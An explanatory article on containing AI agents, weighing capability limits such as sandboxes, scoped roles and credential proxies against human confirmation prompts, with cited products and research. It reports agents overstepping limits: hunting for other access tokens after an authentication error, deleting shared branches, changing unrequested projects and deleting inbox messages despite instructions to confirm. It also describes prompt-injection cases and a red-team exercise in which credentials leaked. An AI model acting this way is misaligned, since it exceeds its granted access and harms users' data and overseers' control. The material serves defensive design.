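# Limiting what AI agents can do versus asking a person before they act

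## How an agent acts, and where it can be stopped

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task by calling tools, such as a command line, a browser or an email account. Coding agents are the most common kind. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, for example, read a programmer's files, edit them and run commands on the programmer's machine. The same access lets an agent wipe a home directory, alter a live database or send a password to a stranger.

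Developers limit that damage in two main ways. Capability removal enforces a limit outside the model, so a dangerous action fails whatever the model attempts. A confirmation prompt holds the action until a person allows or denies it. Limits tend to block useful work along with harmful actions, while the protection a prompt gives depends on how carefully the person considers it. Developers can also have a second model approve or block each action in the person's place, or have the agent work on a copy whose changes the user can discard.

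### The loop

A language model by itself only produces text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, describes how this text leads to actions. The model receives a description of the available tools. To use one, it emits a tool call, a structured request such as "read this file" or "run this command". The harness, the ordinary software around the model, carries out the call and returns the result as text. The model then issues its next call, and the cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the task is finished or the user ends the session.

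An agent might be asked to fix a failing test. The model requests the test file, and the harness opens it and returns the contents. The model then requests an edit, followed by the command that runs the tests, and the harness returns a new error message for it to work on. Because the model never accesses the disk directly, the harness can refuse any request or hold it for approval.

How much the harness can check about a call depends on the tool. For built-in tools, such as those that read or write a file, the harness does the work itself and can check exactly which file is involved. The shell tool, however, runs any command the model writes. The harness can inspect the command's text beforehand, but the program the command starts may do things the text does not reveal. Zhong and colleagues describe a routine build command in a project with a malicious dependency. The user approves a harmless-looking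 command, and the build script reads the user's login key and changes the command-line settings.

### Four places to stop harm

The earliest place to stop an agent is in the rights it holds. An agent on a personal machine normally runs with all of its user's privileges, but someone can instead give it a scoped role, an identity that carries only the rights a task needs. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives the example of an agent with read-only access to a database, which a company can deploy far more widely than one that writes to the live system. A harness can also withhold a tool altogether. According to Anthropic, if a Claude Code user denies a tool by its bare name, the harness removes it from the model's context.

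The next control is the sandbox, in which the operating system or a virtual machine limits the files and network addresses a program can reach. These limits apply while the program runs, so they also cover effects that nobody could have predicted by reading the command.

The third place to stop an agent is between the model's request and the harness's execution of it. A fixed rule, a person or a second model called an action classifier can allow or block each call at that point. According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks its deny rules first, then its ask rules, then its allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. Users can also add scripts, called hooks, that run before the rules. A hook can block a call, but Anthropic notes that a call approved by a hook is still subject to the deny and ask rules.

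Last, someone can undo the action. Version control and backups make this possible, and Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them. Undoing can't reverse effects outside the user's control, such as an attacker having read a leaked password.

Narrow rights and enclosures reduce the blast radius, which is the most damage an agent could do with the access it holds. A check before the call makes damage less likely, but it doesn't reduce the blast radius if a bad action gets through.

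### Why an agent takes a harmful action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four causes. One is overeagerness, where the agent understands the user's goal but goes further towards it than the user would approve. In an example adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and, without asking for help, began searching configuration files for other access tokens, which might have belonged to different work. Another is an honest mistake, where the agent misjudges what its action will affect, such as when it treats a shared resource as a test one. Zhong and colleagues report an agent that tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory, because the command line interprets an unescaped tilde as shorthand for that directory.

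The other two causes are prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in a file or web page the agent reads, and misalignment, where the model pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this kind of misalignment in practice, though it tests every model it releases for it.

Ordinary errors are much more common than attacks in public reports. Zhong and colleagues found that the model was a cause in 168 of their 290 reports. It took a wrong action in 130, failed to follow the user's instructions in 56 and obeyed an attacker's instructions in 21, with some overlap. These figures probably understate attacks, because users are less likely to notice a leaked password than a lost folder.

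Anthropic's containment post includes the user as a source of danger, which the list of four leaves out. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt that looked like routine setup instructions. One step told Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Asking the user to confirm is a weak defence in such a case, because the attacker has already deceived them.

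A limit on what an agent can do works the same way whether the danger comes from a careless user, an inventive model or an attacker. Anthropic points out that none of them can extract a credential from the sandbox if it never enters. A check works only if it detects the danger, and overeager actions are hard to detect because they look like reasonable problem-solving.

### A test that separates the safeguards

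Product names and settings often blur the difference between limiting an agent and asking a person first. If an action the model tries is still blocked after the person says yes, the control is usually a limit rather than a request for approval.

An agent with a read-only credential cannot delete data from a database, even if a person clicks "allow" in the agent's window, because the click doesn't change the rights the database has granted. Someone would have to issue a new credential, which is a separate and more deliberate act. This limit applies only to that one credential, however. An agent that searches for other tokens, like the agent in Anthropic's log, may find one that allows writing.

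Whether a sandbox can stop an action the user has approved depends on who can let commands run outside it. While a command runs inside, the operating system blocks forbidden writes even if someone has approved them. But Zhong and colleagues, who compared six major harnesses, found that most either leave the sandbox off until the user turns it on or, when a command fails inside it, ask the user whether to rerun the command outside. In the second case, the user's approval lets the action happen, so the sandbox only determines when the harness asks. The first version of Anthropic's Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, ran entirely inside a virtual machine, and no process outside could grant an exception.

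A denylist forbids what it lists and permits everything else, so it can block a command without blocking its effect. The harness refuses a listed command without asking anybody, so nobody can approve it. *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of UT Austin course slides, gives the example of a rule against commands that begin with `rm -rf`, the usual way to delete a whole folder. The rule stops those commands, but not a script that deletes the same folder.

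A confirmation prompt lets an action happen after the user approves it. A written instruction to "ask first" is meant to do the same, but the agent can also act without approval. Text in the user's request or in a project's instruction file shapes what the model attempts, but it does not change what the harness allows. Zhong and colleagues count 38 reports in which the model ignored an instruction and 28 in which the instruction had dropped out of its context, for instance when the harness condensed a long session. Because the agent may well stop and ask every time for weeks, a user can mistake an instruction for a confirmation prompt until the agent acts without asking.

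### Both at once: the two settings in Codex

The two safeguards can be used together, and Codex has a separate setting for each. OpenAI's *Sandbox* calls them "different controls that work together". The sandbox mode sets the boundary on what the agent can do. In `read-only` mode the agent can look but not change anything, in `workspace-write` it can edit the project folder without network access, and `danger-full-access` removes the boundary. The approval policy decides when Codex must stop and ask. Under `on-request` it asks when an action would cross the boundary, and under `never` it does not ask. An older policy, `untrusted`, also made Codex ask about actions inside the sandbox. OpenAI retired it in August 2026, according to *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026), and users who want a prompt before a particular command now write a rule for that command.

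OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes how the sandbox and approval settings combine, and the effects aren't obvious from the settings' names. The usual pairing for a project under version control is `workspace-write` with `on-request`. The agent works freely inside the folder but needs a person's approval to act outside it, so this is a form of asking at the boundary. If the user changes `on-request` to `never` and leaves the sandbox on, the boundary becomes stricter, because nobody can approve actions outside the folder and they fail. Only `never` together with `danger-full-access` removes both safeguards. This is bypass mode, in which the agent acts without any prompts, and OpenAI's shorthand for it is `--yolo`.

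An organisation can also set an outer boundary that its users cannot override. At OpenAI, administrators permit employees to use Codex only in its two sandboxed modes (OpenAI, 2026). When Codex requests permission to cross the boundary, an employee can approve that one action or that type of action for the session, though an automatic reviewer handles some requests instead. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a newer form of the boundary, still in beta, in which one named profile holds the rules for both files and network. Claude Code separates limits from approvals less clearly. Its permission rules can block actions or require approval for them, and its sandbox is a separate layer that, as the UT Austin slides warn, is off until the user turns it on.

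Both ideas are much older than AI agents. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should work with the fewest rights the job requires, so that an accident or error does less damage. Its principle of psychological acceptability requires protection to be easy enough to use that people routinely apply it correctly. This requirement applies to both tight limits and frequent prompts.

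### An example: "clean up old branches"

Programmers who use the version-control system Git keep separate lines of work in branches, some only on their own machines and others on a server the whole team shares. Old branches pile up in both places. In another example from Anthropic's log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the server, selected a set by matching a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local branches. No attacker was involved, and on a broad reading the agent was doing what it had been told. It is hard to say whether the agent was overeager or made an honest mistake, but the safeguards would work the same way in either case.

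Suppose the agent has a scoped role that lets it read the shared branches but not change them. The server rejects its attempt to delete them, but the agent can still clean up the local branches. If the user did want the shared branches deleted, someone with wider permissions has to do it. A read-only role is also too narrow if the agent needs to upload its own finished work.

Codex's default sandbox would stop more than that. It turns off the network, so the command cannot reach the server, and makes Git's data folder read-only, so the harmless local clean-up fails too. Under `on-request`, Codex can then show a confirmation prompt asking the user to let the command run outside the sandbox. Under `never`, it cannot ask, so the branches are safe but the job is not done.

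How well a denylist works depends on how its rules are worded. The UT Austin slides suggest a rule against commands that begin with `git push --force`, which overwrite shared history. That rule would miss a command that begins with `git push origin --delete`, which removes a shared branch. A rule against every `git push` would block the deletion, but it would also block every ordinary upload. Elsewhere, the slides put that broader pattern on the list of commands that need a person's approval.

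A confirmation prompt would show the user the deletion command before it ran. A user who noticed that the command targeted the server could refuse it. But if the command contained only a pattern, the prompt might not show which branches it would delete, and a user who approved it in a hurry would delete them all. If the agent had only a written instruction to ask before deleting anything, it might stop, or it might treat "clean up" as permission, and nothing else would prevent the deletion.

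Anthropic designed its action classifier to block this command because the request was vague and the deletion was destructive and irreversible. A filesystem like YoloFS would hold back the deletion of local branches until the user reviewed it. The shared branches are on another machine, where the deletion takes effect immediately, and they can be recovered only if a colleague or a backup still has a copy.

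## The case for taking the dangerous ability away

In the branch example, a read-only role protects the team's work even if nobody reads the agent's command. Removing a capability is appealing because somebody decides once what the agent may reach, and that decision covers every later action, including those nobody thought of.

### The argument

Anthropic divides the risk of deploying an agent into the chance of a failure and the damage a failure could do. Training and safeguards have steadily lowered the chance, but the possible damage grows as people give agents more access. The company's own developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have rejected out of hand a year earlier. Capability removal works on the damage. The argument runs as follows:

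- P1: An agent in regular use will at some point attempt a harmful action.
- P2: No check that rests on judgement, a model's or a person's, catches every such attempt.
- P3: An action fails if the agent lacks the access for it, whatever the model, the user or an attacker intended.
- P4: Most tasks need only a small part of the access that agents usually hold.
- Conclusion: Removing the rest puts a ceiling on the damage at little cost to the work.

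There is good evidence that attacks will happen and that an agent's judgement will miss some of them. On a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, a model since superseded, succeeded about 0.1% of the time, rising to 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, Claude sent out the employee's credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

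P3 is close to true by definition, as long as something other than the model enforces the limit. A warning in the prompt doesn't qualify because, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) points out, it removes none of the agent's capabilities. Flaws in the enforcing software can still let an action through, but engineers can find and repair those flaws more easily than they can keep a person from being tired or deceived.

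A limit also requires careful thought only when someone sets it or a task outgrows it, rather than at each of several hundred tool calls. A tight limit can therefore give an agent more freedom to work on its own. For example, Anthropic publishes a ready-made container for Claude Code so that the agent can run inside it without someone approving each action.

The conclusion is that the harm an agent can do has a limit, but that limit can still be high. Anthropic warns that an agent with any network access can leak whatever data it can read, and that an agent with write access to a project can damage the code in it. Opponents dispute P4 most because it assumes that somebody can tell in advance which access a task needs.

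### A delete command that the database refuses

Suppose a company asks an agent to find out why its sales report counts some orders twice. An administrator has created a database role named `report_reader`, granted it the right to run `SELECT` queries, which only read data, and given the agent only that role's password. The agent finds the duplicate rows and, although nobody asked it to remove them, requests a shell command that sends `DELETE FROM orders` with a condition matching the duplicates.

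The harness runs the command, perhaps because no rule covers it. The database client connects as `report_reader`. Before touching any row, the database checks what that role may do to the `orders` table, finds that it can read but not delete, and returns a permission error. The harness passes the error to the model as text. The agent can then tell the user which rows are duplicates, and someone with wider rights can delete them.

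The outcome would be the same if the agent hid the statement in a script, if a planted instruction asked for it, or if the user typed it, because the database checks the role and not the reasons for the request.

The `report_reader` role protects only against changes to the data. An agent using it can still read every customer's address in the tables it covers, and with network access could copy those addresses elsewhere. The protection also depends on the administrator setting up the role correctly. If it inherits a delete right from a broader role, the administrator may not find out until a deletion succeeds.

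### Scoped roles and short-lived credentials

Giving an agent its own narrow role is uncommon, both on personal machines and in companies. Noyan writes in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that companies typically give an agent a fixed set of credentials covering every task its role might include. Microsoft (2026) warns that an agent without a managed identity and narrow roles may read or change sensitive data it was never meant to access, and that agents working across several systems can spread the effects of one misconfigured permission.

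An agent whose role sounds narrow can still have more authority than it needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) separates five levels at which least privilege applies: which tools the model can see, whether the current step needs the tool it picks, which arguments it passes, how much data comes back, and how much authority it hands to a sub-agent. Many developers restrict only the list of tools. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common agent frameworks and found that they control which tools an agent has but do not, by default, authorise each call. Under those defaults, an agent given an email tool to send a weekly report to one manager can email anyone.

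An agent may need write access for a single step but keep it for hours afterwards, and during that time a planted instruction could lead the agent to use it. *CreepScope* (2026) notes that a system can authorise each call correctly and still fail to keep rights minimal over their lifetime.

Short-lived credentials address the gap. A service that holds the long-term authority issues the agent a token that lists a few rights and an expiry time. The agent attaches the token to its requests, and the receiving system checks both the rights and the time. Once the token expires, nobody can use it, even if they stole it. According to Anthropic, the virtual machine in Claude Cowork receives a token with reduced rights for each session, and the company can revoke it without affecting the user's own login. Claude Code can apply the same idea to network access. In its auto mode, approval for a list of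 extra hosts applies to one command and expires when that command ends.

### Secrets kept outside the enclosure

Many tasks need a powerful credential at some point, for instance to upload code. A proxy, a program that relays requests, can use the credential for the agent without revealing it.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes such a proxy for the web version of Claude Code. Inside the sandbox, Git logs in to the proxy with a credential that works nowhere else. The proxy verifies the credential and inspects the request, for example to check that the agent is uploading only to the branch set for the session. It then attaches the user's real token and forwards the request to GitHub, the service that hosts the code. The real token stays outside the sandbox, so an attacker who takes over the sandbox won't find it there.

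Inspecting the request matters as much as hiding the token, because a proxy that forwarded everything would protect the token from theft but still let the agent do anything the token allows. Restricting the agent to one branch also suits the clean-up example better than a read-only role, because the agent can upload its own finished work but cannot delete a colleague's branch.

On a user's own machine, Claude Code offers a related method that Anthropic calls masking. A command in the sandbox gets a placeholder instead of the real password or token. When the command sends a request to a host that the user has approved for that secret, a proxy outside the sandbox swaps in the real value. If the command prints the secret to a log or sends it to an allowed host that isn't approved for that secret, only the placeholder appears there. The user has to name each secret because Claude Code has no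 built-in list of credentials to protect. By default, a sandboxed command can read nearly the whole computer, including files that hold keys.

### Denylists and allowlists

That default is a denylist, which lets commands read everything except what someone has listed. The same sandbox uses an allowlist for writing, so commands may write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folder the user has added. Network access also uses an allowlist, which starts with no approved domains.

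Omissions are easier to notice in an allowlist, which blocks whatever the programmer forgot to list, than in a denylist, which permits it. If a build tool needs to write to a cache folder that is missing from the allowlist, the build fails, and the programmer sees the error and adds the folder. But when a denylist omits a folder of private keys, commands run normally, and the programmer may not notice until someone has misused a key. Whoever writes a denylist has to foresee every way an agent could cause harm, and an agent that is good at finding unexpected ways to finish a task will find some that the writer missed.

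Security engineers prefer systems that fail closed, meaning that they refuse anything no rule covers. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey of proposed permission systems for agents, lists failing closed among the established principles of access control, alongside least privilege. Claude Code applies this principle even to ambiguous entries. The text `::1:443` can mean either a network address or an address followed by a port number. In a denylist, Claude Code blocks both readings. In an allowlist, it accepts the reading with the port or drops the entry, so that a mistake never permits more than the user wrote.

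Each entry on an allowlist may permit more than it appears to. Anthropic first thought of its list of approved domains as a filter on destinations, but later came to regard each domain as granting access to every function reachable through it. A domain that serves documentation may also accept uploads. People tired of errors also tend to add broad entries, and an allowlist with a wildcard gives little more protection than no list.

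Denylists are still useful for making exceptions within a permitted area. For example, Claude Code's sandbox allows writing to the project folder but blocks writes to certain files in it, such as the agent's own settings and the scripts that Git runs automatically. Allow rules can't override these blocks.

### Why file limits and network limits need each other

An agent with one kind of access could use those protected files to gain another. Anthropic argues that a sandbox has to isolate both files and the network, because an agent can get around either limit alone.

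Suppose a sandbox limits where commands can write but leaves the network open. An attacker could plant an instruction for the agent to read the user's login key and post it to a website. The write limit wouldn't prevent this theft because nothing on the machine changes.

Suppose the sandbox blocks network access but lets commands write anywhere. A command could add a line to the file that the user's shell runs at startup, or edit the agent's settings to permit more. The sandbox wouldn't stop either change, because neither needs a network connection. The next time the user opens a terminal, the added line runs outside the sandbox with the user's full rights, and can send out any data the user can read. Anthropic warns users about this risk if they switch file isolation off, and recommends doing so only for work they trust not to widen its own access.

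With both limits on, Claude Code handles a command roughly as follows. On Linux, the operating system starts the command in a separate network space with no connection to the user's network. The command can reach outside hosts only through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks each requested host against the approved and forbidden domains. On macOS, the operating system blocks connections that do not go to the proxy and checks file access while the command runs. Any program that the command starts falls under the same limits. The malicious build script described earlier could still read an unprotected login key, but it could not send the key to an unapproved host or alter the shell's startup file.

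This sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude Code's built-in file tools, its hooks and the servers that supply add-on tools run outside it. To sandbox everything, a user has to run the whole agent in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime, which applies the same kind of operating-system limits to the entire program.

A virtual machine gives the strongest separation because it has its own kernel, the core of an operating system that controls access to files, memory and devices. A sandboxed program and an ordinary container share the kernel of the machine they run on, so a serious flaw in that kernel could let a program escape. In a virtual machine, an intruder who takes over the kernel still has to break through the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine. Two of the six main isolation mechanisms Anthropic uses for Claude Cowork's virtual machine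 are outside its kernel, so they would still work even if the agent gained full administrator rights inside it.

### Anthropic's three arrangements

Anthropic uses a different enclosure for each of its three main agent products, matching the strength of the enclosure to how well the typical user can supervise the agent.

In claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, Claude runs code in a temporary container on the company's servers. The container has its own filesystem, which lasts for one session. The code cannot reach the user's computer, so it cannot do any harm there. Anthropic's concern is to protect its own infrastructure and to keep customers isolated from one another. The container also limits what Claude can do, since Claude has no lasting workspace and no access to the user's files.

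Claude Code would be of little use under those conditions, because a programmer wants it to work with the files, tools and network connections already on the machine. At launch it could read freely but needed approval to write, run a command or use the network. Anthropic later added the sandbox, which cut approval prompts by 84%. Inside it, the agent can read most of the machine and write to the workspace, but it can't use the network until someone allows it. A person can still approve exceptions. Anthropic considers this workable because the typical user is a developer who can read shell commands and judge their risks.

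Claude Cowork serves office workers, and Anthropic does not expect them to know how to read shell commands. Its example is `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`, which deletes every file ending in `.tmp` in the current folder and its subfolders. Someone who doesn't know the notation can't tell whether the command is routine cleanup or seriously harmful, so asking them to approve it would add a step but very little protection. Anthropic concluded that when judging an exception takes expertise the typical user lacks, administrators should set a boundary that is absolute and always on.

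This is why the first version of Cowork ran entirely in a virtual machine that could access only two folders on the computer, the one the user had selected and one with Claude's own settings. Passwords and keys stayed in the computer's credential store. A misbehaving agent could wreck the selected folder but could not get beyond it unless the user had connected other services.

Anthropic has since made the boundary a little less complete by moving two parts of the product outside the virtual machine. It moved the loop that runs the agent because the whole product stopped working when the virtual machine failed to start. The code that Claude writes and runs stays inside, under the same file and network controls. Anthropic also moved locally installed add-on servers, partly because some have to work with other programs on the computer. Administrators decide which of those servers to enable,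 and each one widens what the agent can affect.

Cowork can give an agent read-only access to the selected folder, read-write access, or read-write access without the ability to delete. The last option suits common office tasks such as sorting and summarising a folder of contracts, where the agent has to create documents but has no reason to delete any. Write access still lets the agent overwrite files, so protecting their contents requires read-only mode or a backup.

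### Does anyone know the smallest set of rights?

All of these limits depend on somebody choosing them well, which is hard to do before the work begins. For example, the tools an agent needs to carry out the tasks in an email depend on what the email says. If the administrator allows too few tools, the task fails, and if they allow too many, the limit gives little protection. Three research systems are designed to replace this guess with a calculation or a test.

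*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) calculates an agent's rights from its plan. Services such as Gmail already group their functions into scopes, which are bundles of rights that a user can grant to an outside program. MiniScope lists the functions each scope permits, and counts one scope as broader than another if it permits everything the other does and more. The agent submits the calls it plans to make, and MiniScope finds the set of scopes that permits all of them with the smallest total number of functions, counting a function once for each selected scope that permits it.

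MiniScope needs this calculation because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 functions can be authorised through more than one branch of the hierarchy, so choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately can grant more access in total than necessary. MiniScope then asks the user to grant the missing scopes once, for the session or permanently. It keeps the real credentials away from the agent and blocks any call outside the grant.

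In tests using invented requests for ten real applications, this added 1–6% to the running time, excluding the time users took to answer. When the researchers had language models choose the scopes instead, commercial models from 2025 found the best set 70–83% of the time, and two open models found it 20–34% of the time. The researchers also found six connectors in ChatGPT and Claude that requested more access than their advertised functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector was presented as read-only, but its permissions covered changing and deleting email and opened 50 functions where 32 would have been enough. This is direct evidence for P4 from a widely used product.

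MiniScope still relies on a person to judge whether a requested scope makes sense. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, between 18% and 60% of requests led to a prompt, depending on the user's habits. MiniScope also does not control what the agent does within a scope, so an agent with permission to send email can send it to the wrong person.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks every tool call against rules about the tool and its arguments, and blocks any call that no rule permits. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then determines whether each change would permit any new call. The system immediately applies changes that only narrow the rules, but waits for approval before applying any that widen them.

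In the researchers' example, a user asks the agent to do the tasks in an email from Alice. A model writes the rules for what the agent may do, and at first they permit only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent emails, sent to the user on Slack, so the model widens the rules, with approval, to allow reading mail and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the rules to allow posting only to that user. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. The agent's attempt to do so fails because no rule permits sending email. An attacker may fool the model into widening the rules, but the approver would still have to accept the change.

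On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on a second benchmark, ASB, from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents completed about as many of their legitimate tasks as before. The researchers had set Progent to automatically approve every change that widened the agent's permissions, as a careless user might. When a person reviewed the rules on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of changes needed approval. These tests used GPT-4o, an old model that is easy to attack. With Claude Sonnet 4, Progent lowered the rate from 6.8% to 0.5%, a similar relative reduction but a much smaller absolute one.

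Calculating permissions from a plan assumes that the plan asks for the right things. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a task needs a permission by removing it and checking whether the task still gets done. The paper applies this test to the instruction files that coding agents read in a project, where an attacker can hide a request. In its example, a programmer asks for a function to be renamed, but the project's file tells the agent to upload an archive to an outside server first. A language model turns that instruction into permissions to read the archive, run the transfer program and connect to the server. Aletheia runs the task once with all three permissions and three more times, each without one of the permissions, always from the same starting state. If the renamed function passes its tests with and without a permission, and removing that permission did reduce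 the agent's access, the task did not need it.

Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious files and 3 of 85 harmless ones. The researchers measured time and cost on the harmless files, which took an average of 44 seconds and $0.22 each. Every run used the same model and the same task, renaming a function. That task needs almost no access, so extra permissions are easy to detect, but a permission that is useless for renaming may be essential for publishing a release. The method also can't find the smallest set of permissions by itself, because an agent with two editing tools can do without either one but not without both.

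Some tasks have no single smallest set of permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish and generated tasks from them. For about 30–33% of the tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office services, and 3.2% of Google's, two or more grants were each as small as possible, yet none contained another. For example, to read the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data service, an agent can hold either a permission that opens 286 functions in 10 services, including some that write, or a read-only permission that opens 565 functions in 27. By a measure that counts functions, like MiniScope's, the permission that can write is smaller. A company more worried about damage than about leaks would want the read-only one.

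A computer cannot always settle the question alone, as the objection says. But choosing between two narrow grants is a much smaller problem than not knowing where to begin, and current models seem able to avoid grants that are plainly too large. Xu gave six models lists of possible grants, and in 99% of 1,708 decisions they picked one that could not be made smaller. That was easier than MiniScope's task, in which the models had to work out the grant themselves.

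Agents still often have more rights than their tasks require. *SkillScope* (2026) checked 68,312 skills (packages of instructions and code that extend an agent) and confirmed that 6,590 of them, nearly one in ten, took actions beyond what the user's task required. The research systems are also not yet ready for ordinary use. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposals, including MiniScope and Progent, and found none that fully combined low user effort, formally defined rules and enforcement that does not depend on a model's judgement. The five commercial agents they tried in mid-2026 mostly relied on frequent prompts to the user or on review by another model.

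## The case for asking a person first

MiniScope and Progent can both prompt a person for approval when an agent requests broader permissions, because software cannot tell whether the user would want to grant them. Supporters of confirmation prompts think many risky actions pose the same problem. Whether such an action is right depends on what the user meant and on circumstances nobody wrote down, so a limit fixed in advance cannot separate the good cases from the bad.

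In the branch example, deleting the shared branches could be the assigned task or a disastrous mistake, and a read-only role prevents it either way. If the agent asks first, it can still do the task, and the person who knows which case it is makes the decision.

### What a fixed limit cannot know

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue that agent security is mainly a problem of how agents and people interact, and that better algorithms alone won't solve it. They see the central task as judging whether an action matches the user's intent. A user cannot list every permission beforehand, because an agent discovers new sub-goals and changes its plan as it works. Many decisions also depend on what an action means in context. A rule can recognise a request to delete every `.tmp` file in a project folder, but whether the deletion is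 safe depends on how the user organises the project and what they keep in those files.

A second model could try to infer the intent, but Wang and colleagues doubt that it can do so alone. Requests are imprecise, and "fix this bug" does not specify which files are off limits. An attacker who can deceive the agent may be able to deceive the second model as well. Requests also omit some of the information, so even a perfect model could not find it there. Wang and colleagues cite a study of software tasks in which letting agents ask the user questions raised task success by up to 74%. That figure measures task completion, not harm avoided, but it suggests that users hold information the agent needs. A more capable model can learn a good deal by reading the project, but not a preference that the user has never expressed.

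This argument compares people with models more than it compares prompts with limits. One of the paper's main examples of a user stating intent directly is a rule that lets an agent read only the files under `/project`, which is itself a limit.

Michael and Roesner make a related point about privacy. A vendor might block an agent from sending passport details to any site except recognised airlines. That rule is too strict for someone who books through a specialist travel service and too loose for someone who never wants to share a passport number. But each of those users could set their own limit, so prompts have an advantage only when the same user would answer differently on different occasions.

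Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed a practitioner who had given an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent changed other projects too. It had access to them, so it broke no limit, but it went beyond the request. A tighter limit would have prevented this, but the user would have had to think of setting one for that task and changing it for the next.

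The argument from context also holds only if the person answering the prompt has the right to decide. A customer service agent deals with many people whose goals conflict, and Michael and Roesner note that no single customer's wishes should determine what the agent may do for them. A customer who wants an undeserved refund would click "allow", so the company has to set a limit or send the prompt to an employee.

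### Prompts in products and in research

Companies already rely heavily on people to oversee agents. Wang and colleagues examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent works, 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, and 14 let users write policies. None used a model to check each action against the user's original request, although researchers had published five papers on that method. Wang and colleagues treat this as a natural experiment that favours human judgement, but it is fairly weak evidence, because an approval prompt is easy to build and wide adoption does not show that it prevents harm. The products were also changing, and by early summer Michael and Roesner found that both Claude and Codex could have a model review actions in the user's place.

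Of the 21 proposals in Michael and Roesner's survey, 12 try to spare users the work of specifying permissions, and five of those predict the rules from context without asking users for any. Only three proposals have the user judge, while the agent works, whether an action is acceptable.

Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents, and four asked the user for permission at least some of the time. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action its permissions covered, and they found no way to approve anything in advance. By contrast, its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail without asking.

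### What makes the harness ask

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a common design that it calls an approval gate. The harness first blocks any action that matches a deny rule, then runs any that an allow rule covers, and refers the rest to a person. Claude Code also has ask rules, which make the harness ask a person about particular actions even if a broader rule would allow them.

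Suppose a programmer allows the agent to read files and run tests, denies commands that overwrite shared history, and writes no other rules. The agent runs tests without interruption, and the harness blocks any attempt to overwrite shared history. No rule covers a command to delete a shared branch, so the harness pauses and shows the command to the programmer. If the programmer approves, the harness runs it. Otherwise, the harness returns a refusal to the model.

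Huang and Zhou suggest sorting actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo them. Low-risk actions can then run automatically, which saves the person's attention for the rest. The categories are hard to get right because coarse ones delay safe work and very fine ones are hard to maintain.

A harness can also use a label on the tool to decide how to handle a call. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) built a proxy that does this. When the agent connects to a set of tools, a model reads each tool's name, description and expected inputs, and labels the tool by what it can do, such as delete, send or spend. The user's rule for that label then decides whether the proxy allows a call, blocks it or asks a person. If several rules apply, the proxy follows the strictest. If no rule applies or the model is unsure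 of the label, the proxy asks.

Yan tested the model on 100 held-out tools, many of them deliberately difficult. Its main label matched the human annotators' for 90% of the tools, and its full set of labels matched for 69%. A missed label matters most when it hides something dangerous, because a tool that can delete but is labeled only "read" may run without a prompt for approval. The model also relies on a description written by the tool's developer, so a dishonest developer could try to hide what the tool does. Yan did not test this kind of attack.

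All these triggers work in the harness, outside the model. Telling the agent to ask is a much weaker safeguard, as a safety researcher learned when an agent began deleting messages from a real inbox despite instructions to confirm before acting.

### How far a "yes" reaches

A person who clicks "allow" may be approving one action, every similar action in the session, or every similar action from then on. Approving one action at a time keeps the advantage of context, because the person judges each case with its details in view. Broader approvals save time, but they create allow rules, often when the user is impatient to continue.

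Permissions therefore tend to grow. Wang and colleagues point out that each "always allow" widens what the agent may do, but they found ways to narrow it again in only two of the 21 products. Michael and Roesner found a similar gap in research. Only six of the 21 proposals clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those six allow it only between sessions.

In Claude Cowork, Michael and Roesner could not withdraw permission to read or delete files in a folder once they had granted it. New sessions started without the permission, but old sessions still had it when reopened. Someone who approves a deletion for one afternoon's work might not expect the approval to still apply when they reopen the conversation weeks later.

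The name of a setting can also mislead. In the Claude chatbot, Michael and Roesner set the creation of email drafts to "Needs approval", and Claude created a draft without asking. The browser's log showed that the request was marked as needing no approval. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic. A draft does little harm, but the user had chosen to be asked first, and the only stricter setting was to block the tool.

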